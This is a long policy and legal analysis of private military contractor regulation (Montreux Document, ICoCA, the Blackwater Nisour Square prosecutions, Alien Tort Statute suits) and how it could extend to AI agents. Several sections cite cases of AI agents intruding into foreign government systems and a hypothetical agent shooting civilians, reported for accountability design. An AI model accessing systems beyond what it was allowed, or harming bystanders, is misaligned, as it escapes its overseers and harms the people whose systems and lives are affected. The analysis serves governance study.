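Because the Document addresses states, the security industry asked Switzerland for a way to hold companies directly accountable. The result was the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, adopted in November 2010. Its 70 provisions cover the use of force, detention and company management, and prohibit abuses such as torture (Buzatu and Siebens, 2024, *Defining State Responsibility for Private Military Security Companies (PMSCs)*). More than 700 companies signed it, but nobody had the job of checking whether they complied.

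In 2013 governments, companies and civil society organisations set up the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) to do so. Each group holds four of the twelve board seats. A decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group. The companies therefore cannot pass a decision alone, but three of their four representatives can block one by withholding their votes.

Full member companies must be certified by an outside auditor by the end of their third year. Affiliates do not seek certification, but they accept monitoring and assess themselves every year. Anyone harmed by a member or affiliate can complain. Buzatu and Siebens count 33 complaints against member companies since 2015 and six companies found to have broken the Code.

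The association depends heavily on its members' customers. Switzerland requires membership by law for certain security services abroad. The United Nations, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States have policies requiring it of some contractors. A company that leaves the association can therefore lose business, even though the Code is voluntary.

Lubin (2025), in *AI Broke the Code*, points out that the association cannot compel anyone to produce evidence and has no binding way to settle disputes. He also reports that the number of participating states and companies has fallen significantly, but the association's own figures show growth. Its member governments rose from three in 2017 to ten in early 2026, according to ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), and its company membership has grown by nearly 18 percent a year since 2022, according to its *2024-2025 Annual Report*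 (2025). Buzatu and Siebens counted 142 member companies, far fewer than the 700 original signatories, but those signatories had not submitted to any monitoring.

### What states changed

Forty-six participating states had a specific law on private military and security companies by the Document's fifteenth anniversary, according to the FDFA's interview *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*. The Document did not prompt all of these laws. South Africa, for example, passed its first law on foreign military assistance in 1998, before the Document existed.

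The Montreux Document's influence shows more clearly in Switzerland's own law, which draws heavily on its good practices. In 2010 Aegis Defence Services, a British company that worked for the US Department of Defense in Iraq and Afghanistan, opened an office in Switzerland. The Swiss government had led the Montreux negotiations but still had no federal law on such companies, and the public debate over Aegis added to the pressure for one. Since 2015 the law has required companies to declare security services abroad before providing them. Officials had examined more than 2,500 declarations by the time of the interview.

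Evidence that the Document protects civilians is weaker than its supporters suggest. DCAF's *Joining the Montreux Document reduces the incidence of violence against civilians* (2022) cites a finding that violence against civilians was 72 percent lower where governments involved in the Montreux process hired contractors. DCAF has an interest in that result because it runs the secretariat of the forum where participants discuss the Document. The finding comes from Penel and Petersohn's *Commercial Military Actors and Civilian Victimization*, which uses participation in such agreements as a sign that a government is satisfied with existing international norms. Governments of that kind may have hired more careful contractors anyway, so the association does not show that joining made anyone safer. The study's title also dates it to 1980–2011, and the Document did not exist for most of that period.

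### Critics and defenders

Critics object most to the lack of enforcement. No institution investigates a participating state that ignores the Document. The participants' forum, founded in December 2014, met annually until 2021, but Buzatu and Siebens reported in 2024 that it had not met in person since. DCAF's *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) finds that lawsuits against the companies remain "all too rare" because of unclear jurisdiction, gaps in national law and weak courts.

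*Addressing risks to human rights and the rule of law* (Orlando, 2025), a report for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, calls the existing non-binding rules insufficient. The committee's draft resolution asks for a binding instrument and lists minimum requirements for states to meet in the meantime. These include assessing the effect on human rights before authorising a company's operations, requiring enough insurance to compensate victims, and being able to prosecute nationals who commit crimes while working for such companies abroad.

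The Montreux Document's good practices for home states rely on a home state's willingness to supervise its companies, so they are of little use when that state is using a company to fight a war. Russia financed and supported the Wagner Group, a Russian private army, in Ukraine even though Russian law prohibits private military companies.

Defenders reply that a treaty would probably have achieved less. Buzatu and Siebens cite the UN convention against mercenaries, which governments began negotiating in the late 1970s and adopted in 1989. It entered into force only in 2001, has 37 parties, and is rarely enforced. They argue that a new treaty on security companies would also lack the support of important states and might weaken existing obligations. The recent UN talks partly support their argument. Governments have been negotiating an instrument on these companies since 2017, and at the April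 2026 session some still worried that the proposals conflicted with their existing obligations or would burden lawful businesses.

This is a good defence of choosing a non-binding text, but it doesn't explain why the good practice for home states is weak. Since none of the good practices are binding, the Montreux Document could have recommended that home states require a licence, as it did for territorial states.

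### Which state is which for an AI agent

The contractor case fits the Document's scheme best. Suppose a Norwegian border agency hires an Irish company to screen visa applicants. The company's AI agent uses an American developer's model, runs in a Finnish data centre and breaks into a police database in Kenya. Norway is the contracting state, Ireland the home state and Kenya the territorial state.

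| Role in the Document | Counterpart for an AI agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting state | The government that hires a company to run the agent | There is none if the company is working for itself or for a private customer |
| Territorial state | The country where the agent does harm | Its government may not know that the agent is there |
| Home state | The country of the company that runs the agent, which is the developer's country if the developer runs it | The model may come from a developer in another country |

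In this example, the Document would give the United States and Finland only the duties that all other states owe, although the American developer could change the model and the Finnish host could shut down the servers. One could call Finland a second territorial state because the agent runs there, but nothing would happen in Finland to alert its authorities.

In 2008, the closest equivalent to the model's developer was the manufacturer of a guard's rifle. The Document's provisions on weapons mainly concern whether the security company acquired them lawfully and whether international law allows their use. Mouratidi (2026), in *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, explains why this is not enough for military AI. Developers' choices about data and design shape how the system behaves, and developers keep updating it after the sale. Some governments would prefer to maintain the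 systems themselves but lack the expertise. In this respect, a model is more like a service than a rifle, so a new version of the Document should give the developer's country duties of its own.

The Document also sets out no duties for private clients, though its preface suggests that companies and other clients might find the good practices useful. In the hackers case, the people who gave Claude its tasks were customers of an American company. China could be compared to a contracting state if a Chinese ministry hired them, but otherwise no state would have that role.

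In the laboratory case, OpenAI was training its own model, so there was again no contracting state. The United States would be the home state and Australia the territorial state. Both helped to draft the Document, but Australia could not have refused a licence to an agent that nobody had told it about. The scheme would therefore rely on its recommendations to the home state, which are its weakest.

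### Three good practices rewritten for agents

Some of the practices can be adapted without much difficulty:

| Good practice from 2008 | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Before hiring a company, take into account its past conduct and that of its staff | Before hiring a company, obtain a record of unauthorised actions by its agent and by others built on the same model; check again after every major update |
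| Require staff to be identifiable on duty, if security allows | Require the agent to identify its operator to the systems it contacts, and give a contact who can stop it at any hour |
| Home states consider licensing security services abroad | Home states require a licence before a company gives an agent capable of breaking into networks open access to the internet, including during training |

The check on past conduct has to be repeated because an update can remove an old fault or introduce a new one. Bernard (2025), in *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies*, proposes a similar check for security companies, which would have to review whether a new technology is lawful before using it, much as states already review new weapons under the First Additional Protocol. He expects procurement to be the main means of enforcement, since most of these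 companies buy their technology rather than make it.

Identification would help with accidents more than with spying. Services Australia learned of the June 2026 intrusion only in September, when OpenAI told it. If the agent's traffic had carried an identifier, the agency could have traced the operator from its own server logs, provided someone was checking them. An intelligence service would not want its agents to identify themselves, and the security exception would probably let it avoid the rule.

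The licence is the biggest change from the original because it is required rather than suggested and covers training inside the company as well as services sold abroad. It is also the only one of the three that would have given American officials a reason to examine OpenAI's arrangements before the agent entered the Medicare portal. Regulators would have to decide which agents are capable enough to need a licence, and companies in stricter countries would complain about competitors elsewhere. The 2008 practices partly address that complaint by recommending that home states harmonise their licensing systems.

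### Peacetime harm and agents that nobody can train or prosecute

The Document's title limits it to armed conflict, and much of Part One restates the law of war. Most of the harm in the four cases happened or would happen in peacetime. According to the preface, the obligations and good practices may be instructive in comparable situations, and a state can run a licensing system at any time. But the duties concerning the Geneva Conventions would not help Australia or the Kenyan police. The human rights duties still apply in peacetime, though it is disputed whether they protect people abroad. Part One does not address when a remote intrusion violates another state's sovereignty.

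Many of the duties also depend on there being a person to train, discipline or prosecute. A government can require guards to learn the rules on the use of force, and send home anyone who breaks them. A model's ability to recite the Geneva Conventions is poor evidence of what it will do when a server denies it access, so the buyer has to test its behaviour. Dismissing one agent does little, because other copies of the same model may have the same fault. The equivalent of sending a guard home is to suspend every copy until someone has found the cause.

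Prosecution is a bigger problem. Statement 27 makes superiors liable for crimes committed by the people under them, but an agent cannot commit a crime because the law does not recognise any intent in it. A prosecutor would therefore need to prove that the manager personally committed an offence, such as knowingly ordering the agent to attack civilians. Replacing "personnel" with "agents" throughout the Document would leave Statement 27 with almost nothing to apply to.

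### Proposals for AI and digital security services

Buzatu and Siebens come closest to proposing a Montreux Document for this field. They suggest using the Document and the Code as models for putting the UN's voluntary norms on cyberspace into practice. Governments, companies and civil society would meet in a forum, write a code of conduct for those active in cyberspace, and use outside audits to check compliance. The proposal covers digital operations generally and does not deal with agents that choose their own steps.

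Buzatu directs ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and security. The foundation's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a toolkit of more than 500 pages on the responsible use of technology by private security companies. ICoCA supported the project and then held an expert workshop in March 2025, according to its *Technology, Accountability and Governance* (2025). The toolkit could help the firm that screens visa applicants if that firm counts as a security provider, but it would not directly address a laboratory training a general model.

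Others want to change the existing texts. Bernard would extend the Montreux Document and the Code to cover operations in cyberspace and give more attention to privacy, since their drafters were concerned mainly with physical force. Lubin wants the Code to impose duties from the design stage. Its Article 25 requires companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights or the law of war. He argues that this duty comes too late for AI, because designers may build the cause of the harm into a product before anyone uses it.

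The March 2025 draft of the UN instrument already covers some services provided in cyberspace. It would also ban states from outsourcing combat, detention and interrogation. Lubin notes that an earlier list of functions reserved for states also included intelligence collection and police powers. Under the shorter list, governments could still hire a company whose agents gather intelligence abroad.

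UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* proposes voluntary guidelines for companies, similar to the Code but without an oversight association. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* mentions forthcoming guidance on applying the law of war to digital activities, from an initiative that has involved more than 100 states and other participants. Neither would cover an ordinary company's agent that enters a foreign ministry's server in peacetime.

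A Montreux Document for AI agents would be harder to draft than the 2008 original, which could restate the Geneva Conventions because every state had accepted them. States still disagree about whether remote entry into a computer violates sovereignty and whether they have a binding duty to prevent it. A new Part One would have to leave those questions open or record the disagreement. Governments could agree on much of Part Two anyway, since Britain and the African Union do not need to agree about sovereignty to require a contractor to keep its agent's logs.

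## Nisour Square and the prosecution of the Blackwater guards

The Montreux Document relies on national courts to punish contractors who commit serious crimes. The best-known such prosecution followed the shooting of Iraqi civilians by Blackwater guards in September 2007. American prosecutors needed seven years to convict four guards and twelve to obtain lasting sentences, and the president pardoned all four a year later. Convicting anyone for the acts of an AI agent would be harder, because the Blackwater guards were people who had fired weapons in a crowded square in front of dozens of witnesses.

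### What happened in the square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded in Baghdad near an American diplomat. Blackwater, which was protecting the diplomat under a State Department contract, sent a team called Raven 23 in four armoured vehicles to support the evacuation. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Nicholas Abram Slatten* (2017), the team's shift leader, Jimmy Watson, ignored his orders to go to a checkpoint and took the convoy to Nisour Square, a traffic circle he intended to close.

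The guards and Iraqi police stopped the traffic. Two or three minutes later, witnesses heard two shots, which killed Ahmed Al-Rubia'y, a medical student driving a white Kia with his mother beside him. Two Iraqi police officers went to the car and signalled to the convoy to stop shooting. The car rolled forward. Guards then fired on it heavily, killed his mother and set the car alight with grenades. They then shot at people who were running away or hiding south of the square, and fired more shots as the convoy left.

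The guards' lawyers argued that their clients had mistaken the Kia for a car bomb (Associated Press, 2019). A Blackwater analyst had flagged that type of car a few days before the shooting. Someone in the convoy radioed that the team was under fire, and two witnesses thought they heard an AK-47. But nobody at the trial testified to seeing an insurgent's weapon.

American prosecutors counted 14 dead at Nisour Square, including two boys aged nine and eleven, while an Iraqi investigation counted 17, according to Rediff's *Blackwater guards found guilty in 2007 Iraq killings* (2014). The appeals court gave a combined total of at least 31 killed or wounded. Rogin (2020), in *How the Blackwater pardons could have a lasting impact*, gives 17 killed and 24 wounded, and adds that the FBI found at least 14 of the 17 killings unjustified. The lower figure may therefore partly reflect which deaths the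 authorities considered criminal. The count also depends on when it was made, because one victim, a civil engineer, died of a brain injury more than a year after the shooting, according to his family's lawyer in The Intercept's *I Sued Blackwater for the Massacre of Iraqi Civilians*.

### Why Iraq could not prosecute

Many Iraqis wanted a trial in Iraq, but Order 17 of the Coalition Provisional Authority (2004), the American-led body that governed the country after the invasion, prevented one. The authority issued the revised version of the order on 27 June 2004, the day before it handed power to an Iraqi government.

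The order made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi legal process, including arrest, civil suits and criminal trials, for anything they did under the terms of their contracts. If a contractor's government certified that the contractor had acted under the contract, Iraqi courts had to accept the certificate as conclusive. Such a certificate would have defeated any argument by Iraq that no contract called for shooting people as they ran away. The contractor's government could also waive the immunity in writing or prosecute the contractor itself. The United States would not let Iraqi courts try the guards, so only American courts could.

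### A law written for the Defense Department

Most American criminal law does not apply abroad. The military used to court-martial civilians who accompanied its forces overseas, but the Supreme Court stopped this, ruling in 1957 and 1960 that courts-martial denied these civilians their constitutional rights. For the next forty years, many crimes by American civilians abroad went unpunished unless the host country chose to prosecute.

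Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) in 2000 to close this gap. The Act lets federal courts try people employed by or accompanying the armed forces abroad for crimes that carry more than a year in prison. At first it covered only the Defense Department's civilian staff and contractors. After the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, where some contractors worked under an Interior Department contract, Congress extended it in 2004 to other agencies' contractors, but only to the extent that their employment "relates to supporting the mission of the Department of Defense overseas".

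Blackwater's guards protected diplomats for the State Department. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that this work supported the military's mission as well.

### From the first indictment to the last sentence

State Department officials interviewed the guards soon after the shooting. The guards had to answer, and in return the department promised that nobody would use their answers to prosecute them. The interviews helped officials learn quickly what had happened, but also nearly ended the criminal case.

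In December 2008 prosecutors charged five guards with manslaughter and weapons offences. A sixth, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. Ridgeway lived in California, but prosecutors arranged for him to fly to Washington so that the FBI could arrest him there. The government may try a crime committed abroad by several people wherever it first arrests one of them.

A federal judge dismissed the case on 31 December 2009 because some grand jury witnesses had relied on interviews that the guards had been compelled to give. The government may not use compelled statements, or evidence it finds through them, against the person who made them. The appeals court revived the case in 2011. It agreed that the guards' statements could not be used against them, but told the judge to work out separately for each defendant how much of the other evidence the statements had tainted. The Justice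 Department then appointed new prosecutors, who took the case to a new grand jury. The department dropped the charges against one guard.

The government made another mistake with Nicholas Slatten, the team's best marksman, whom it accused of firing the first shots. The 2011 ruling had not revived the charges against him, and the time limit for manslaughter expired before prosecutors indicted him again. The appeals court criticised the government's "inexplicable failure" to act sooner. Murder has no time limit, so prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder instead.

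In October 2014, after a trial of two and a half months, a jury convicted Slatten of murder. It found Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard guilty of voluntary manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence. Slatten received a life sentence and the others 30 years and one day each. The 30 years were the mandatory minimum for the firearms offence, and the extra day was for all the manslaughter and attempted manslaughter convictions.

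The appeals court upheld the government's jurisdiction in August 2017 but overturned Slatten's conviction. Shortly after the attack, a co-defendant had said that he himself fired first, but the jury never heard this. Slatten was therefore entitled to a separate trial at which his lawyers could use the statement. Two of the three judges also held that a mandatory 30-year sentence was cruel and unusual punishment for guards who had used government-issued weapons in a war zone. Judge Judith Rogers disagreed because the trial judge had already offset the long firearms sentence with a token sentence for the other crimes.

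Slatten's second trial, in 2018, ended without a verdict. A third jury convicted him of murder that December, and in August 2019 he again received a life sentence. The following month the judge resentenced Slough to 180 months, Liberty to 168 and Heard to 151, according to HSToday.

### The argument over jurisdiction

The guards' lawyers argued that MEJA did not apply, because the guards were contracted to protect diplomats, which federal law makes the State Department's responsibility. They had support from Gordon England, the deputy defense secretary at the time of the shooting, who had stated that the guards were not supporting the Defense Department's mission.

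The appeals court looked at the guards' job as a whole. By 2007 the military and the diplomats were both trying to rebuild Iraq's government and public services. Blackwater had also taken over escort duties from soldiers, which an army colonel testified had freed platoons to train Iraqi forces. The court read "to the extent" as a limit on time only, so it was enough that the job supported the military's mission when the crime took place.

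Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented on this point. If any connection with the mission were enough, she wrote, Congress could have used the word "if" instead of "to the extent". When the mission is to rebuild a country, nearly every federal contractor there has some connection with it. She would have asked whether the guards were directly or indirectly supporting the military when they entered the square. She thought the question was close but that a reasonable jury could say yes, since the guards had freed soldiers for other work. She objected that the instructions allowed the jury to rely on unrelated jobs, such as Blackwater's help to army units under fire, so she would have ordered a new trial.

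Brown's reading fits the words of the Act better, but it would not have put the guards beyond the law. Durso and Mayer (2021), in *Blackwater Pardons were the Right Call*, go much further and call the link with the Defense Department a fiction. They write that MEJA covers only people under military authority, but the 2004 text contains no such condition. Their objection to prosecuting people under such an uncertain law is stronger, since people should be able to tell in advance which country's criminal courts can try them. Even Leahy (2011), a senator who had helped pass the Act, told colleagues that the country's ability to hold the guards accountable "remains in doubt".

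### The pardons

President Trump granted all four men full and unconditional pardons on 22 December 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Presidential Pardons* notice told victims that American law offers no way to appeal a pardon. The White House cited the men's military service, their support from the public and nine Republican members of the House, and prosecutors' recent disclosure of possible links between the lead Iraqi investigator and insurgent groups.

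Durso and Mayer accept that the guards committed unjustified homicide, but defend the pardons because they think the government convicted them unfairly. They wrongly claim that the appeals court let prosecutors use the compelled statements. They also object that nobody matched a bullet from the scene to a guard's weapon. That is a weakness in the evidence, though teammates testified about who had fired and in which direction. The possible bias of the Iraqi investigator is more troubling, because prosecutors had relied on him to collect evidence and to confirm that none of the victims were insurgents. A court could have examined that on a motion for a new trial, and might have ordered one. The courts had already given Slatten new trials and cut the other men's sentences by half or more.

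The pardons reversed the outcome that victims had been told to expect from the American justice system. Haider Ahmed, whom the guards had shot four times, had travelled to Washington to testify, and after the pardons he asked why he had bothered. Five UN experts called the pardons "an affront to justice", according to UN Geneva's *US pardons Blackwater guards*. They argued that the pardons violated states' obligation under the Geneva Conventions to hold war criminals accountable.

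American juries convicted the guards of ordinary crimes, so the experts' argument depends on showing that the killings were also war crimes. The United States could reply that it had prosecuted the men and that they had spent about six years in prison. Still, a duty to prosecute would mean little if a government could try its contractors and then release them at will.

### Money for the families and the claim Iraq did not bring

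In October 2007, Iraqi government investigators demanded that Blackwater pay $8 million to each of the 17 families ($136 million in total). The US embassy offered condolence payments of around $10,000 per death, without admitting liability, and some families refused them.

Survivors and relatives also sued the company in the United States. Blackwater settled one group of claims in federal court in January 2010, paying about $100,000 for each death and $20,000 to $30,000 for each injury, according to news reports. Six more families and victims sued in North Carolina, where the company had its headquarters. Their lawyer, Paul Dickinson, writes in The Intercept that the case moved from state court to federal court and back. The company settled it in 2012 for an undisclosed sum. None of these settlements produced a judgment on whether Blackwater was liable.

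Iraq appears never to have made a formal claim against the United States under the law of state responsibility. It demanded compensation from Blackwater, cancelled the company's licence and, in 2010, ordered about 250 of its former employees to leave the country. Yet Iraq had a good case for attributing the guards' conduct to the United States. Armed protection of diplomats in a war zone is probably an exercise of governmental authority, and the guards were doing that work under a US government contract. Under Article 7, Watson's disobedience would not have been a defence for the United States. But in 2007 Iraq's government depended on American troops to survive, which may explain why it pursued the company instead.

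### Immunity ended in Iraq, but the American gap remained

Iraq negotiated an end to the immunity in a security agreement with the United States, which took effect on 1 January 2009 and gave Iraqi courts the primary right to try contractors working for American forces. The change also affected contractors from other countries. In 2011 an Iraqi court sentenced Daniel Fitzsimons, a British guard who had shot two colleagues, to 20 years in prison. Later that year Iraqi leaders refused to give American troops immunity if they stayed beyond 2011, partly because of the memory of Nisour Square.

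In October 2007 the House of Representatives voted 389 to 30 to extend MEJA to contractors of every federal agency working near a military operation abroad, but the bill did not become law. In 2010 Leahy and Representative David Price proposed the broader Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which would have removed any doubt about jurisdiction over contractors for bodies such as the State Department, according to Mother Jones' *Accountability Time for Contractors?* (2010). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a new version in 2011, according to Human Rights First's *Senate Judiciary Committee Passes Bill on U.S. Civilian Contractor Accountability Abroad*, but Congress never passed it. Leahy tried again in 2014. A 2015 version made no progress after its introduction, according to ProPublica's *S.1377* (2015). Congress did pass a narrow law, the *Promoting Travel, Commerce,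 and National Security Act of 2016*, which covers American personnel stationed in Canada for border security.

The gap still seems to be open in 2026. In *U.S. Bullets, U.S. Law*, Southey (2025) considers whether MEJA would apply to American guards accused of shooting at people seeking food in Gaza. A private foundation with a US government grant hired the guards' companies, and there was no formal American military mission for them to support. Southey calls this use of MEJA novel and uncertain. Congress does not appear to have passed a general law on civilian contractors since then.

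Other laws cover part of the gap. Southey points to the War Crimes Act, which Congress expanded in 2023 so that American courts can try anyone later found in the United States. The expansion matters mainly for foreign guards, because the Act already covered American offenders. The Act also generally requires an intentional killing of someone taking no active part in the fighting, so it would be hard to apply to an honest mistake or an AI malfunction. Civilians accompanying the military in some overseas operations can face a court-martial under a 2006 law, though older Supreme Court rulings cast doubt on its use against American citizens.

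MEJA probably would not cover a contractor that screens visa applicants for the State Department in a country with no American military operation. If one of its employees attacked an applicant on the street, the host country might be the only one able to prosecute.

### What the jury needed to know

Even with jurisdiction settled, prosecutors had to show which guards had fired and what they were thinking. The evidence against Slatten included his position in the vehicle, his rifle and a comment to Ridgeway about shooting someone in the head. Witnesses said that he despised Iraqis, saw himself as avenging the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had previously fired first to provoke a response. This evidence helped prosecutors overcome a claim of self-defence and convict him of murder. But it was not overwhelming. Two Iraqi police officers said that the first shots came from a gunner on a vehicle's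 roof, whereas Slatten was inside.

Prosecutors could not prove which bullets Liberty had fired. Teammates said he was in the driver's seat of a vehicle from which someone was shooting, and Ridgeway testified that Liberty had admitted firing blindly through a porthole with his rifle across his lap. The appeals court accepted that he could still be guilty of aiding and abetting, because gunfire from several guards had left people with nowhere to run and the jury could infer that Liberty knew the shooting was unjustified and carried on. The court reversed one of his attempted manslaughter convictions because no evidence connected him to the victim.

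The prosecution also depended on willing witnesses. The government brought more than 30 Iraqis to Washington to testify, and several of the guards' colleagues testified too. Most members of Raven 23 had not fired, which made it harder for the defendants to claim that anyone in their position would have.

Finally, someone in government had to keep pursuing the case through a dismissal, several appeals and a missed deadline. Joe Biden, then vice president, publicly promised in 2010 that the administration would appeal the dismissal. Few victims of a contractor's misconduct can expect that much attention, and even in this case the next administration pardoned the four convicted guards.

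### Replacing the guard with an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent controls the roof guns on such a convoy. A company analyst reports that insurgents may be using white Kias as car bombs. The agent reads the report, sees a white Kia approach the convoy and opens fire. No person has pulled a trigger, and the agent cannot commit a crime.

American law can treat a person as the killer if he deliberately uses something else to kill. If a guard told the agent to fire at every car in the square, prosecutors could charge him with murder much as if he had fired the gun himself. The case is harder if the agent shot civilians when everyone wanted it only to protect the convoy.

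| Person | What prosecutors would have to prove | Possible offence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator watching the screen | The operator saw that the car was harmless and had time to stop the agent | Manslaughter, or murder if the operator wanted the deaths | The agent may fire within a second |
| Supervisor who sent the system out | The supervisor knew that it had fired on harmless cars before | Involuntary manslaughter | Warnings may never have reached the supervisor |
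| Engineer who set the threshold for firing | The engineer knew the setting endangered bystanders and ignored the risk | Involuntary manslaughter | Many people may have shaped the setting |
| Manager who reported test results to the government | The manager knowingly hid earlier failures | Fraud or false statements | A conviction would punish the lie, not the deaths |

Involuntary manslaughter is the most likely homicide charge, because it does not require an intention to kill. In federal law it covers a death caused by a lawful act done "without due caution and circumspection", and courts generally require gross negligence and some awareness of the danger. A supervisor who had read three reports of the agent firing on taxis and sent it out again unchanged could be guilty, while the analyst who wrote the report about white Kias would almost certainly be innocent.

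Aiding and abetting would be less useful to prosecutors than it was against Liberty, because it requires someone to have committed the main offence and an agent cannot commit one. If the supervisor committed manslaughter, prosecutors could charge a colleague with knowingly helping the supervisor, but not with aiding the agent.

Cases involving automated vehicles and aircraft suggest who would face charges if an AI agent did harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver who was supposed to be watching the road, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, American prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot accused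 of misleading regulators about the flight-control software. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Prosecutors can identify the last person who might have intervened, or someone who signed a misleading document, much more easily than the person whose design decision caused the deaths.

Congress also did not foresee that a contractor in the United States might supervise an AI agent that does harm abroad. Under MEJA, a contractor counts as employed by the armed forces only if present or living outside the United States in connection with the job. Blackwater's guards had to be in Baghdad to shoot there, but an operator could supervise a convoy's agent from an office in Virginia. MEJA would then not apply to the operator, even if the contract were with the Defense Department. Prosecutors would need another law, but the federal offence of conspiring in the United States to kill someone abroad would not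 cover carelessness, and it is uncertain whether Virginia could prosecute a careless killing in Baghdad.

Jurisdiction is less of a problem when the agent breaks into a computer. Suppose the State Department is the customer in the contractor case, and the visa company's agent enters the foreign police database. Whichever department signed the contract, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can apply to computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. But prosecutors would have to show that a person intentionally accessed the database without permission. An operator who asked the agent to "check for criminal records" probably did not intend a break-in the first time. If the operator had seen the agent's log of twenty earlier break-ins and gave it the same task again, a jury could reasonably infer intent. The Act exempts lawfully authorised intelligence and law-enforcement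 activity by American agencies, which might protect a contractor whose agency had approved the intrusion.

The foreign country could prosecute the operator under its own law and, unlike Iraq in 2007, would normally not have to respect a contractor's immunity. It would still need to get custody of the operator, and a government that had benefited from the intrusion might refuse to extradite its contractor.

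An agent's logs could provide better evidence than the witnesses in Baghdad did. The logs may record what the agent detected, which instructions it received and whether it warned the operator. Engineers could also run the same model on the same images to see how often it fires. This evidence would help prove what the agent did and what people could have known. To show that the supervisor had read a warning, prosecutors would still need emails, meeting notes or a colleague willing to testify.

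Investigators would also have to avoid the State Department's mistake in 2007. After an incident, an agency may threaten to remove contractor staff who refuse to explain what went wrong. Under American law, prosecutors could then be unable to use those compelled answers against the people who gave them. The agency should secure the logs first, since a company generally cannot withhold its business records by invoking the right against self-incrimination. It should also keep the content of any compelled interviews from the prosecutors.

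Governments could make prosecution easier by requiring each contract to name a supervisor with the authority and duty to stop the agent. Congress could make it a crime to recklessly fail in that duty, whether the supervisor was in the United States or abroad. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the supervisor wanted anyone harmed. Companies might give the title to a junior employee with no power to delay a deployment, so the law would also have to cover any executive who overruled the supervisor or withheld the staff and information needed to do the job.

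## Civil suits by victims of military contractors

A criminal case like the one over Nisour Square depends on a prosecutor willing to bring it, and a president can pardon anyone convicted. Victims can start a civil suit themselves, against the company as well as its employees. Because Blackwater settled, the law on such suits comes mainly from other cases, especially those that Iraqis brought over their treatment at Abu Ghraib prison in late 2003. The Supreme Court changed much of this law in three decisions between February and June 2026.

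### The Alien Tort Statute and ordinary tort law

Foreign victims have sued under the Alien Tort Statute and under ordinary tort law. The statute, which Congress passed in 1789, lets federal courts hear "any civil action by an alien for a tort only" if the tort violates international law or an American treaty. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) traces the statute to an assault on a French diplomat in Philadelphia and a New York constable's entry into the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant, both in the 1780s. Lawyers hardly used the statute for almost two centuries. Then in 1980 a federal appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue over the torture of their teenage son, and victims of abuses in many countries brought their own suits.

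The statute gives courts jurisdiction but does not list the wrongs a victim can sue over. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court assumed that it covered three offences the English jurist William Blackstone had described in 1769: piracy, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and violating safe conducts (official promises of protection to travellers). The court also left judges some room to allow claims based on modern international law, if the rule was clear and widely accepted and acting without Congress was prudent. Lower courts allowed several such claims, but the Supreme Court never approved one.

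A victim who sues for assault, battery or negligence under the ordinary tort law of an American state, such as Virginia or South Carolina, does not have to show a breach of international law. This helps in torture cases, because international law generally defines torture as the act of an official or someone acting for a government, while a battery claim does not depend on who employs the attacker. In the D.C. Circuit's *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), an Abu Ghraib case, Judge Laurence Silberman described the dilemma facing Iraqis who sued for torture under the Alien Tort Statute. They had to connect the contractors to the government, but a closer connection strengthened the contractors' claim to share the government's immunity.

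### Defences based on the government's role

A contractor can defend itself by arguing that the victim is really complaining about something the government did. The oldest version of this defense comes from *Yearsley* (1940). A company built dikes in the Missouri River, as its government contract specified, and the current washed away almost 100 acres of a farm. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out the government's instructions unless it exceeds its authority or the government had no power to give that authority.

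Contractors came to call this "derivative sovereign immunity", implying that the government's own immunity from suit extended to them. The Supreme Court rejected that description on 25 February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (text on FindLaw). GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees sued because it made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them a dollar a day for other work. GEO argued that the government had directed these policies, but the trial judge found nothing in the contract that instructed GEO to adopt them.

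GEO wanted to appeal before trial, which a defendant can usually do only if it claims a right not to stand trial. All nine justices agreed that it had to wait. Justice Elena Kagan explained that *Yearsley* protects a contractor only when the contractor has acted lawfully, so it is a defence to liability and not an immunity. A contractor may now have to hand over its records and sit through a trial before an appeals court considers the defence. That should strengthen victims' position in settlement talks.

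*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects companies that build what the government orders. A Marine pilot drowned after a crash because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward, as the contract required. His father argued that under Virginia law it should have opened inward. The Supreme Court held that federal interests override state tort law in such a case if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known only to the supplier. The Court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer can meet both the contract and a state's safety rules, so a victim can generally sue it for omitting a safety feature.

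The broadest defence drew on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many suits against the US government but keeps its immunity for claims arising from the military's "combatant activities" in wartime. The Act expressly excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency. In *Saleh*, the D.C. Circuit nevertheless extended the policy behind the exception to Titan, which supplied interpreters at Abu Ghraib, and CACI, which supplied interrogators there. Its test barred state tort claims whenever a contractor was "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority".

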